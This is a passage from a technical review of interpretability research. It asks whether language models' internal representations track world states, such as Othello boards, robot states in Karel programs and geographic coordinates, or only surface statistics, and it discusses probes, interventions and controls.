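Suppose the network stores s and m as separate directions in its activations. A probe then has to multiply them to recover the colour. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of s and m, which cannot reproduce their product. The product is +1 when s and m match and −1 when they differ, but any weighted sum has the same average over the two matching cases as over the two differing ones. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication, and Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes had learned to do this.

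The same equations show that the two descriptions are recodings of each other. Suppose one state map gives the colour of every square, the other gives the owner, and both give the player to move. Multiplying every occupied square by s turns the first map into the second, and multiplying by s again reverses the change. This works for every position, including unreachable ones, so no Othello game can show which of the two the network follows. The 99.6 per cent is evidence about how the network stores the board, not about which structure in the game it tracks.

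Nanda and colleagues make a similar point with gravity. If a network calculated the force between two bodies and had a neuron whose activation was the square of the distance between them, one could call the neuron a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. Vafa and colleagues point out that the inductive bias probe from the orbit experiments does not distinguish between the two Othello descriptions.

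The form still matters for changing the network's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues could make the network treat an opponent's disc as the current player's by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 0.12 for the older method of many small adjustments and 2.72 without an edit. They also found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier moves, that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

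An internal intervention can distinguish the two forms even where no input can. A network that stores each disc as mine or yours needs to track whose turn it is only until it has computed ownership, whereas one that stores colours still needs the turn to find the legal moves. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a similar network and edited the direction for the next player's colour. The edit worked best in the first layer and had to be stronger in later ones. After an early edit, the internal board changed over the following layers until it roughly matched the new order of play, with some mistakes. This fits a network that uses the turn to compute ownership, then uses ownership to find the legal moves.

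### What a forced pass can separate

A network could decide which discs are "mine" from whose turn it is or from the parity of the move number (whether it is odd or even). These match in a game without passes, because black moves whenever the number of moves so far is even. Nanda and colleagues labelled their probe data by parity, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes the same labels.

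A forced pass separates whose turn it is from the parity of the move count. Suppose black makes the 41st move and leaves white without a legal reply. White passes and black also makes the 42nd move. The number of moves is now even, so parity implies that it is black's turn, but under the rules it is white's. A network that follows the turn should predict white's legal moves, and one that follows parity should predict black's. Turn and parity also give opposite "mine" and "yours" labels for every disc until another forced pass makes them agree again.

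This works only if the list of moves doesn't mark the pass. If "pass" were an entry in the list, the length of the list would again show whose turn it is. Li and colleagues' data has a symbol for each of the 60 playable squares and none for passing, so a pass appears only as two moves in a row by the same colour.

No published study appears to report separately how well a network performs on positions after a forced pass. Baldwin explains the problem and labels the positions by the actual turn. A probe for the next colour was right more than 99 per cent of the time, but this score covers all positions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, also replay each game to find out whose turn it is, but they skip the positions where a player has to pass and give no separate score for the positions that follow.

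The low error rate is indirect evidence that the network tracks whose turn it is rather than going by parity. Suppose one game in a hundred had a forced pass ten moves before the end. A network that went by parity would predict moves for the wrong player in the last ten of that game's sixty positions. If half of these predictions were illegal, the network's overall error rate would be about 0.08 per cent, eight times the rate Li and colleagues measured. Baldwin says only that passes appear occasionally in random games, so they could be rare enough to weaken this argument.

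Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate towards the end of the game, and wondered whether the network stops computing the full board there or whether the computation is too difficult for it. Forced passes, which happen mostly late in the game, might also explain part of the drop. If the network tracks whose turn it is, its correct answers after a pass would be scored as wrong on every occupied square under parity labels. Scoring the same probe against both turn and parity labels on these positions would show which one the network follows and whether passes contribute to the drop.

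### Two boards with the same legal moves

The choice between the whole board and the legal moves is different because the legal moves are not a recoding of the board. The board determines the legal moves, but many boards allow the same ones.

Two short games provide an example. Columns are lettered A to H from the left, and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from the top. White starts on D4 and E5, and black starts on E4 and D5. Black opens at D3 in one game and at C4 in the other, and white replies at C5 in both.

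| Moves so far | Black discs | White discs |
|---|---|---|
| D3, C5 | D3, D4, E4 | C5, D5, E5 |
| C4, C5 | C4, D4, E4 | C5, D5, E5 |

In both positions, black's only legal moves are B6, C6, D6, E6 and F6, but the boards are different. If black plays C6, white can reply at C3, E3 or C7 in the first game, but at C3, E3 or B5 in the second.

A network that follows the whole board should have different internal states for the two positions, while one that keeps only the legal moves should treat them as the same. We can't tell which kind a network is from its next prediction, because the correct prediction is the same in both positions. The correct predictions differ one move later, but that doesn't force the network to represent the two boards differently now, since a transformer has access to the whole list of moves at every step and can work out the new position from that.

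Vafa and colleagues therefore applied their inductive bias probe to five network designs trained on Othello, fine-tuning copies of each on random labels for boards. The designs were the transformer; two older recurrent networks, the RNN and the LSTM, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory; and Mamba and Mamba-2, newer designs that also keep a running memory. Before fine-tuning, every network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99 per cent of the time.

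They then split the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different legal moves. A score of 1 means a network separates the boards perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't separate them at all.

| Network | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
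| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

A learner that followed the whole board would score 1 in both columns, while one that followed only the legal moves would score 0 in the first and 1 in the second. All five networks fall between these two cases. They confuse boards more often when the boards have the same legal moves, but they still tell many such boards apart.

The gap may also arise partly because boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common than other pairs, which could lead a network to confuse them. The scores don't correct for this. They also cover only the first ten moves of the game, because Vafa and colleagues built the test from 210 openings that reach one board by playing the same moves in different orders. They did this so that a network couldn't score well merely by recognising two lists of moves as reorderings of each other.

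In this test, the transformer trained on Othello was worse at distinguishing boards than an untrained copy, scoring 0.624 overall against 0.843. The two scored almost the same for treating equal boards alike. In another test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

Their transfer tests suggest instead that the networks keep more than the legal moves. They fine-tuned the networks to say whether black or white had more discs, which depends on every occupied square, not just those that decide the next move. The transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for an untrained one. It also did better at judging whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half of the board, with 96.5 per cent against 85.5. If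 the network had kept only the legal moves, its earlier training would have helped little with these tasks.

### How both results can hold

The edits show that the network uses the squares of the board to find legal moves, and the fine-tuning results show that it tends to rely on the legal moves when it learns a new task. These findings are compatible if the network works out the board in its middle layers and the legal moves in its last ones. An edit changes the network's representation of the board before the later layers use it. Fine-tuning starts from a network whose final activations are already used to predict legal moves, so with only 100 labelled examples of a new task, the network may learn to use the legal moves more easily than the board.

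Baldwin's edits of whole boards support this order. Baldwin replaced all the activations at one layer with activations calculated from the board of a different game, in roughly 28,000 combinations. The network predicted moves for the substituted board most accurately when the replacement came after the fourth or fifth layer. The internal board mostly reverted to the original game after earlier replacements, while later ones erased what the network had already computed about the legal moves.

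Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the network's internal board was completely right and the first at which its legal moves were. From about the 30th move on, the legal moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. With few empty squares left, a simple rule about an empty square and its neighbours may be enough to find the legal moves. But when they edited the internal board in 1,000 positions from this half of the game, the average error still fell from 1.988 to 0.112. The network seems to have a shortcut to the legal moves but also to use the board.

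The edits also can't test every square, so the two findings don't conflict. Li and colleagues, and later Nanda and colleagues, judged an edit by the next legal moves. If a square has no effect on those moves, editing it gives the same result whether or not the edit works. The edits therefore can't show that the network keeps an accurate record of such squares, which are exactly the squares that distinguish following the whole board from following only the legal moves.

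Editing an irrelevant square can also change a relevant one by accident. Baldwin turned a white disc in the corner A1 black, which should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the network gave a legal move at B4 a low probability. The direction for A1 overlapped with the one for B2, so the edit had changed both squares. A change in the output after such an edit would not prove that the network had used the irrelevant square.

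Vafa and colleagues also trained their own, larger transformer, with twelve layers instead of eight, so the two sets of results come from different networks. A direct test of the explanation would be to fine-tune copies of one network, some from its middle layers and others from its last layer. If the explanation is right, the middle-layer copies should separate boards like the two in the table, and the last-layer copies should tend to confuse them.

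### Other architectures and local rules

The internal board appears in more than one transformer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples and report accuracies of up to 99 per cent. The features were very similar across models.

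A transformer works out the board less neatly than the edits might suggest, because it has to combine partial results. It can't update a finished board after every move, as a programmer's code would. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) explains that a transformer processes all the moves in parallel, layer by layer. If the board after move 20 is complete only at the fifth layer, then so is the board after move 21, and it is too late to calculate one from the other.

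The network appears to update its internal board with many local rules, each covering a particular pattern of discs. According to Cao and colleagues, Lin and colleagues found a neuron in an early layer that responds to a move that traps discs and helps to change their owner in the internal board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) looked for such rules systematically and described each neuron by the combination of squares that activates it. Cao and colleagues report that it found neurons for the trapping rule mainly in the fifth and sixth layers.

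A network that uses local rules can still be following the board, because those rules compute the state of each square. But they add another candidate for what it follows: the board as the rules calculate it, which matches the true board on nearly every training position and may differ from it on rare patterns. Some rare failures appear when the network plays on by itself. Cao and colleagues had Li and colleagues' network generate 1,000 games, and 885 were legal from beginning to end. Going wrong in about one game in nine means few errors per move, but still more than a perfect copy of the game's rules would make.

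The training data affect how closely the network follows the board. Li and colleagues also trained a network on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 games between human experts, keeping the rest for testing. Its top prediction was illegal in 5.17 per cent of cases. Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vafa and others that tested such a network with two openings that lead to the same board. The network predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after the other. When the experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games passed the test with two openings. Expert games follow common sequences of moves, so a network can predict them fairly well from move order, but in random games the board is a much more reliable guide.

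Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, separated the list of moves from the board in the opposite way, by having the same list lead to two different boards. They trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the outermost trapped discs change colour. Many lists of moves are legal in both games but give different boards and different next moves. The networks used nearly the same internal directions for the squares in both games, and edits using directions from one game worked almost as well in the other.

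The network's choice of rules depended on a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers. Chawla and colleagues gave the network move lists that fit both games and measured how it divided its probability among moves legal in only one of them. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48 per cent. That share rose to 68 per cent when the researchers pushed the components towards ordinary Othello, and fell to 1 per cent when they pushed them towards the variant.

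Disabling the same components reduced the total probability of legal moves only slightly, from 99.9 to 96.4 per cent. But the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.15 per cent. A test on typical games would have missed most of this effect, because it occurs mainly on the few inputs where the two sets of rules differ.

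## Does a code model follow a program's meaning or its text?

A computer program is like a list of Othello moves in that each entry changes a state the list doesn't show. A network that writes programs might track that state, or it might work only from the text. Researchers tested Othello networks by editing the board state represented inside them. With programs, they can also change what the commands mean while leaving the network and its input unchanged.

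### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a network on programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. Their grid was eight by eight, with obstacles and markers, and they used five commands. "move" takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle blocks it, "turnRight" and "turnLeft" turn it on the spot, and "putMarker" and "pickMarker" add or remove a marker on its square. They left out loops and conditions, so each command produces exactly one new state.

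Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five starting grids, the five grids that a program turns them into, and the program itself, a random list of six to ten commands. A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict this text one token at a time. The text never included the grids produced partway through a program. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new sets of grids.

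Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the activations at each step, averaged over the layers, to predict the direction the robot faced, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. For the state after the network's next command, a linear probe scored 63.2, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1, and a probe with two hidden layers 82.3.

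The network can't have memorised all of these states. Every training program had at least six commands, so the state after each of the first five commands never appeared as a final grid. The strongest probe still read the robot's position correctly in 93.3 per cent of cases after one command and 74.9 per cent after five.

### When the probe does the work

These scores have another possible explanation, which Jin and Rinard call the syntactic record hypothesis. The activations might contain only the starting grids and the commands so far, and the probe might learn to execute the commands itself. Unlike the network, the probe is trained on the correct intermediate states, so it could learn what each command does.

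A code model might represent the robot's state or only the program's text. These differ because different programs can lead to the same state. For example, two right turns leave the robot facing the same way as two left turns. But the starting grid and the commands always determine the state, so a powerful enough probe can compute the state from the text. A high probe score alone therefore can't rule out that the model only records the text.

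A common control, used in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), is to retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels. This detects a probe that can fit arbitrary labels, but it doesn't test whether the model records only the program's syntax. No rule connects shuffled labels to the program, so even a probe that had learned to execute the recorded commands would fail on them.

Jin and Rinard made false labels that still followed from the program by a rule. They kept the program text and the activations fixed, gave the commands new meanings, and executed each program again to get new states. They then trained a new probe to predict the new states from the same activations. The new probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the first probe learned the original ones if the activations hold only a record of the text, but should do worse if they hold the robot's actual state.

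The experiment used two sets of new meanings. The flipped set swaps left and right turns. The adversarial set changes every command: "move" turns the robot left, "turnRight" moves it forward, "turnLeft" turns it right, "putMarker" turns it left and "pickMarker" turns it right. The table tracks a robot that starts at (0, 0) facing north on an open grid. The first coordinate counts squares east and the second counts squares north.

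| Command | Original meaning | Flipped meaning | Adversarial meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | (0, 1), north | (0, 1), north | (0, 0), west |
| turnRight | (0, 1), east | (0, 1), west | (−1, 0), west |
| move | (1, 1), east | (−1, 1), west | (−1, 0), south |
| turnLeft | (1, 1), north | (−1, 1), north | (−1, 0), west |

The probes scored as follows:

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
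|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe scored highest on the original states, so Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis. The control also exposed some misleading scores from early in training. At one point the network answered every task with nine "pickMarker" commands, which don't move the robot, so a probe could score well by learning almost nothing. The original and flipped scores were about equal during that period.

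### Why the gap narrows

The flipped scores are close to the original ones because the two sets of states are nearly recodings of each other. On an open grid, the flipped robot's path is a mirror image of the original. A probe that can extract the true state and the starting direction can compute the flipped state by reflecting the true one. Only obstacles and the edge of the grid break the symmetry. If an obstacle stood at (−1, 1) in the example, the flipped robot would stop at (0, 1) while the original one still reached (1, 1).

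The reflection swaps east and west if the robot starts facing north, but north and south if it starts facing east. If the network stores compass directions, a linear probe can't apply this reflection, for the same reason that it couldn't recover the colour of an Othello disc from its owner and the player's turn, but a probe with a hidden layer can. Accordingly, the gap between original and flipped scores falls from 5.9 points with the linear probe to 1.7 with the strongest probe.

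A strong probe can also compute the states itself. If the activations contain the commands, a probe with unlimited capacity and training data could execute them under any meaning and score equally well on all three sets of states, even if the network also stored the robot's actual state. A very weak probe would show no gap either, because it couldn't read any of the states. The gap should therefore be largest for some probe in between, and the adversarial gap fits this pattern, rising from 10.1 points to 12.4 and then falling to 6.2 as the probe gets stronger. The gap measures how easily a probe can read the original states compared with the new ones, not how much information the activations contain.

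### The answer was in the prompt

The original states had another advantage because the network's input included the final grids, which Jin and Rinard had computed with the original meanings. Near the end of a correct program, the robot's true state is close to one already in the input, so the final grids could help a probe for the original meanings more than a probe for the new ones.

An experiment in the appendix replaced the final grids with empty ones and fed the network the commands of existing programs. The network could no longer predict the next command, so the fairest comparison uses the state after the latest command it had received. The strongest probe scored 82.5 for the original meanings, 82.4 for the flipped and 77.7 for the adversarial, and the linear probe scored 60.5, 59.8 and 51.5. The original meanings kept a lead over the adversarial ones but lost almost all of their lead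 over the flipped ones.

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) points out a problem with the adversarial meanings. The marker commands originally did not change the robot's position or direction, but under the adversarial meanings they turn the robot. The new states may therefore be harder to work out from the text, which would lower the score even if the activations held only a record of the text.

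They trained a similar network for this second study and chose a fairer set of meanings. "turnRight" now turned the robot left, "turnLeft" moved it forward and "move" turned it right, while the marker commands kept their meanings. Command names are arbitrary, so a network trained under these meanings would have had exactly as hard a task as the real network. They also used random programs and replaced the final grid in the input with the starting grid, so that the input no longer revealed the original meanings.

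The original states were still easier to read. For states after six to ten commands, the gap was about 12 points with one hidden layer and 15 with two. For states after fewer or more commands, which the network had never received as final grids, it was about 4 points with one hidden layer and 7 with two. So a stronger probe doesn't always narrow the gap. Swapping only "move" and "turnLeft" gave nearly the same results, but swapping only the two turns gave a gap of around zero.

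The evidence against a bare record therefore comes from the meanings that change what "move" does, not from the near-zero result for swapped turns. If the network stores how far the robot has turned from its starting direction, a probe has to add that turn to the starting direction to get the original state and subtract it to get the flipped one, and subtracting is no harder than adding.

The same leak would be much worse in a network whose training text includes the program's states. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes networks trained on execution traces that list the values of a program's variables after each statement. A record of such text already contains the true states, so a probe would read them more easily than reassigned ones even if the network only copied the text.

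### From stored states to used ones

Reassigning meanings changes what the probe is trained to predict but not the network's input. The network writes the same program whichever probe the researchers train, so the scores are evidence about what it stores but can't show what its later computation uses. Jin and Rinard found that the linear probe's score and the share of correct programs rose closely together over the second half of training (R² = 0.904). This would make sense if the network used the state to choose commands, but both could also improve with training without either depending on the other.

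A direct test would be to edit the activations halfway through a program so that they represent the robot as facing west instead of east. If the network uses that direction, the commands it writes next should make up for the change and still bring the robot to its goal.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) ran a test of this kind on a different task. Their 37.8-million-parameter network processed 17-line programs that assign numbers to variables and variables to one another. It had to give the value of the variable named in the last line. For example, if k is 2, j equals k and w equals j, the value of w is 2. The network got more than 99.9 per cent of new programs right.

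To find out how it did so, they changed the number at the start of the chain, ran the network on the altered program, and copied selected activations from that run into a run on the original program. When they copied only the activations along the ten directions that best predicted the number, the network gave the altered program's answer in 92 per cent of cases. Later computation therefore depends on the stored value, a dependence that the Karel probes could not establish.

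The network also relied on the text. Early in training it mostly answered with the number on the first line. Long chains often start there, so this helped it reach 56 per cent accuracy. It later learned to follow the chain but kept the shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, both methods give the same output, so the output can't show which one the network used. But the copied activations showed that on those programs the number usually went straight to the end of the text in an early layer, without passing along the chain.

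In larger models, a probe can often read an answer well before the model can use it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a code model with about seven billion parameters, short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to read the answer from the activations. They also copied the activations into a run whose prompt contained the question but not the code, and checked whether the remaining layers produced the answer. On average, the probe could read the answer 10.7 layers before the remaining layers could produce it, or 38 per cent of the model's depth.

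They also compared pairs of programs with the same meaning but different text, one with a loop and one with each repetition written out. A probe could read the answer at about the same depth in both, but the model more often failed to output it for the written-out version. For programs with two variables, they copied the feed-forward outputs of two late layers from the loop run into the matching written-out run. This corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers, while copying from an unrelated program corrected none. The program's text therefore affects the model's output even when a probe can read the right answer from both versions.

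A successful intervention does not always show what a model normally does. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave a model with 1.4 billion parameters lists that paired six names with tasks, and asked for the task that went with one name. The model was wrong in 272 of 400 trials, but a probe read the right task in 225 of those. In another set of 400, pushing the activations in the direction of the task the probe read raised accuracy from 32 to 75 per cent. They caution that the unmodified model may not use that direction at all.

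### New meanings in the prompt

Researchers can also tell the model the new meanings, so that its output has to change. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven language models programs in a small version of C, along with formal rules for executing them, and asked for the final values of the variables. One version swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". Another replaced the operators with letters from a rare ancient script. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on short programs for five of the models, with the rules in one of two notations.

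| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The first two models could follow rules for largely unfamiliar symbols, but rarely when the rules contradicted a familiar symbol's usual meaning. Scores also depended on the notation. On swapped meanings, QwQ scored 7 in one notation and 71 in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled short programs almost perfectly, but on machine-generated ones, typically about 800 lines long, swapping the meanings cut its score from 69 to 39. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the low scores may not apply to current models.

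A right answer under swapped meanings is good evidence that the model used the rules it was given, since the familiar meanings would usually give a different result. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model relied on the text alone. If "+" stands for subtraction and the model computes 5 + 2 as 7, it has not applied the new rule, but it may still have executed the program step by step under the old one.

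## Do a language model's place representations follow geography or word statistics?

In Othello or Karel, a few rules generate the true state, so an experimenter can calculate it after every step. Ordinary text about cities follows no such rules, and a language model trained on it is exposed to two structures, the cities' locations and word statistics (how often words appear near one another in text). The two mostly agree, because people tend to mention nearby places together. If a model's internal states for cities match a map of the world, they may follow the cities' locations or word statistics that resemble the map.

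### A map decoded from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama-2 language models the names of 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and famous buildings. They trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at each name's last token. For the largest model, the probe's predictions on names it had not seen reached an R² of 0.91. The plotted predictions form a recognisable map of the world. Probes with a hidden layer did only slightly better, at 0.93.

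Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the activations only record which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could then learn one latitude and longitude per country and put every place at the centre of its country. Its predictions would look like a map, even though the model represented only country membership.

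To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to locate that country's places. The error for each place was the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, because the model might also have features for larger regions. A feature for "Scandinavia" would lead the probe to put Norway near Sweden even if it had not been trained on any Norwegian places.

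They also switched off single neurons that responded to location in a smaller Llama-2 model. Switching off one neuron worsened the model's predictions most in sentences that give a town's climate type. Switching off another worsened them most in sentences like one calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. These neurons therefore affect the model's predictions, but a model could learn which places go with "Europe" or a tropical climate from either geography or word statistics.

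Some researchers still take recovered coordinates as a sign of an internal world model. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) rank texts and places along a direction in a model's output vectors and present the order as another sign that such models represent the real world.

### Why word statistics resemble a map

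Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how a map can arise from counts of word pairs. Let Pᵢⱼ be how often words i and j appear close together, as a share of all such pairs, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the shares of each word alone. They measure association by

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

M is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and (3 − 1)/(½(3 + 1)) = 1 if they appear together three times as often. Simple methods for turning words into vectors, such as word2vec, use only counts of word pairs. They choose the vectors so that the inner product of any two is close to M for that pair of words.

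Karkada and colleagues' central assumption is that, for place names, M depends only on the distance between the places. They call this translation symmetry, because moving every place by the same amount in the same direction would leave all the associations unchanged. They prove that, under this assumption, the main patterns of variation among the vectors are waves across the map, and the longest waves are the strongest. If association fades slowly with distance, the longest wave along a line of towns runs from low values near one end to high values near the other, so it gives a rough coordinate. A linear probe can add shorter waves to correct the errors, much as a Fourier series builds a straight slope from sine waves.

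They also calculate how quickly the errors shrink. Let r be the number of patterns the probe can use and D the number of dimensions, which is 1 for dates and 2 for a map. For places on a regular grid whose edges join up, the squared error of the best probe, relative to the spread of the coordinates, has an upper limit that falls roughly as

r^(−1/D).

On a map, quadrupling the number of patterns halves the limit. This explains why a linear probe can recover coordinates from word vectors trained without coordinates.

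The evidence for the assumption is stronger for time than for place. Karkada and colleagues measured associations between months and between years on Wikipedia and found that they depended mainly on the interval. For places, they built a model of the 48 contiguous US states in which association falls exponentially with distance. The model's waves looked like the patterns in word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. But the model's associations were calculated from map distances, so a network that followed geography itself would match the model just as well.

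Another of their experiments shows that the resemblance is hard to break. After they removed every count of two months appearing together, the word vectors for the months still formed a circle in almost the right shape, because other words also give information about the season. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August". The researchers expect the same of geography, so deleting every sentence that mentions both Lyon and Geneva might hardly move the model's representation of either city.

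Word statistics depart from the calendar around the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that the curve formed by the word vectors for years has kinks at those dates. A representation that followed only the calendar would stay smooth, so the war years can help show whether a model's representation of time follows the calendar or word statistics.

### The same places without a language model

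If word statistics resemble a map, a fair test of a language model should compare it with word statistics alone. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) made this comparison with 3,527 cities and found that the language models of the time predicted coordinates no better than word2vec. All of them typically missed by thousands of kilometres. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the models were small, but did not run the comparison on their own data.

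Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used the places that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, with the same split between training and test names and the same kind of linear probe. The simplest representation of a place was the average of fixed vectors for the words in its name. One collection of these vectors, GloVe, gives each word 300 numbers based on the words it appears with. No network processes the name, and the order of its words makes no difference.

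An average of word vectors can't distinguish London in England from London in Ontario, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. The vector for a place reflects both the words around links to its article and the articles linked with it. The table compares these vectors with two language models on 5,984 test places. In cells with two numbers, the first is for latitude and the second for longitude.

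| Representation | Explained variance (R²) | Median error | Order within countries (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the place itself | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
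| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

The fixed vectors for places explain as much variance as the language model Pythia-2.8B. Barenholtz points out that the vectors have two advantages. Each is already matched to a particular place, whereas a language model has to identify the place from its name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the list of places. The comparison is therefore unfair to the language model, but the result shows that fixed word associations can support most of the decoding.

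The median errors give less support to word statistics. Pythia's median error is half that of the fixed vectors for places, although the two explain the same variance. Because R² depends on squared errors, Pythia must make more very large errors to get the same score. It places most names fairly precisely but puts some in the wrong part of the world, while the fixed vectors are less precise across the whole map.

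Explained variance is also a poor measure of a map because differences between countries account for nearly all of it. Barenholtz calculated that a predictor that gave every place the average coordinates of its country would reach an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the scores of any representation in the table. For the last column, Barenholtz therefore subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates and correlated what was left. A representation that contained only the country would score 0, and a perfect map would score 1.

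Every representation scores low on this measure, though Llama-2 scores highest. When Barenholtz replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, which removes any ordering of places within a country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage comes mostly from sorting places into the right country, which richer word associations should also improve.

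Another of Barenholtz's results suggests that the last column understates how much order the activations contain. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest. Its R² was only about 0.01, but its correlation within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe on the same places. Differences within countries make up only 3 or 4 per cent of the total variance, so they hardly affect R², and the original probe was fitted mainly to differences between countries.

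Barenholtz then removed whatever the averaged word vectors could predict beyond the country. The correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing a random part of the same size. So the word vectors capture some of the order within countries, but most of it remains after removing what they predict. This result rules out a model that stores only a list of countries, but it doesn't rule out word statistics, since Llama-2 learned from far more text than these vectors did and can use words in context.

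A probe on fixed vectors could use associations between place names and other words. Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors were most similar to the names of places in the east, west, north or south. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to American universities such as "purdue" and "baylor", and southern ones to "dengue". Some of these words tracked latitude or longitude with correlations of up to 0.45, although none of them gives a coordinate.

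### What holding out a continent tests

Barenholtz also trained probes on places from all but one continent and tested them on the continent left out, repeating this for five continents. The probes failed for every representation. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the overall average location.

| Representation | R², random test places | R², continent held out |
|---|---|---|
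| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | −0.52 / −0.89 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 / 0.60 | −0.40 / −0.94 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 / 0.79 | −0.31 / −0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.89 | −0.22 / −0.64 |

The fixed vectors for places scored −0.03 and −0.68. With the Americas held out, the probe on Llama-2 had a median error of 152 degrees of longitude, which is most of the way to the opposite side of the world.

The test shifts the distribution for the probe, not for the model, so it doesn't show that Llama-2 lacks a map that extends from one continent to another. Llama-2's training text covered every continent, including the Americas, and the model processed "Lima" the same way whether or not the probe had American examples. But without those examples, the probe's training data didn't show how to convert activations for American places into degrees. In the terms of the ant experiment, applying the probe there meant extending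 h beyond the range in which anyone had checked it.

A model with a perfect map could fail this test. Suppose its activations held each place's exact position on a globe. On the equator, a place at longitude λ would then have the coordinates cos λ and sin λ, and a linear probe could only form a weighted sum of these two numbers and a constant. With examples between 0 and 180 degrees east, it might learn

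longitude = 90 − 90 × cos λ.

This is exact at 0, 90 and 180 degrees and off by at most 19 degrees in between. The Galápagos Islands lie on the equator at about 90 degrees west, where cos λ is 0. The probe would put them at 90 degrees east, in the Indian Ocean, even though the model's own map had them in the right place.

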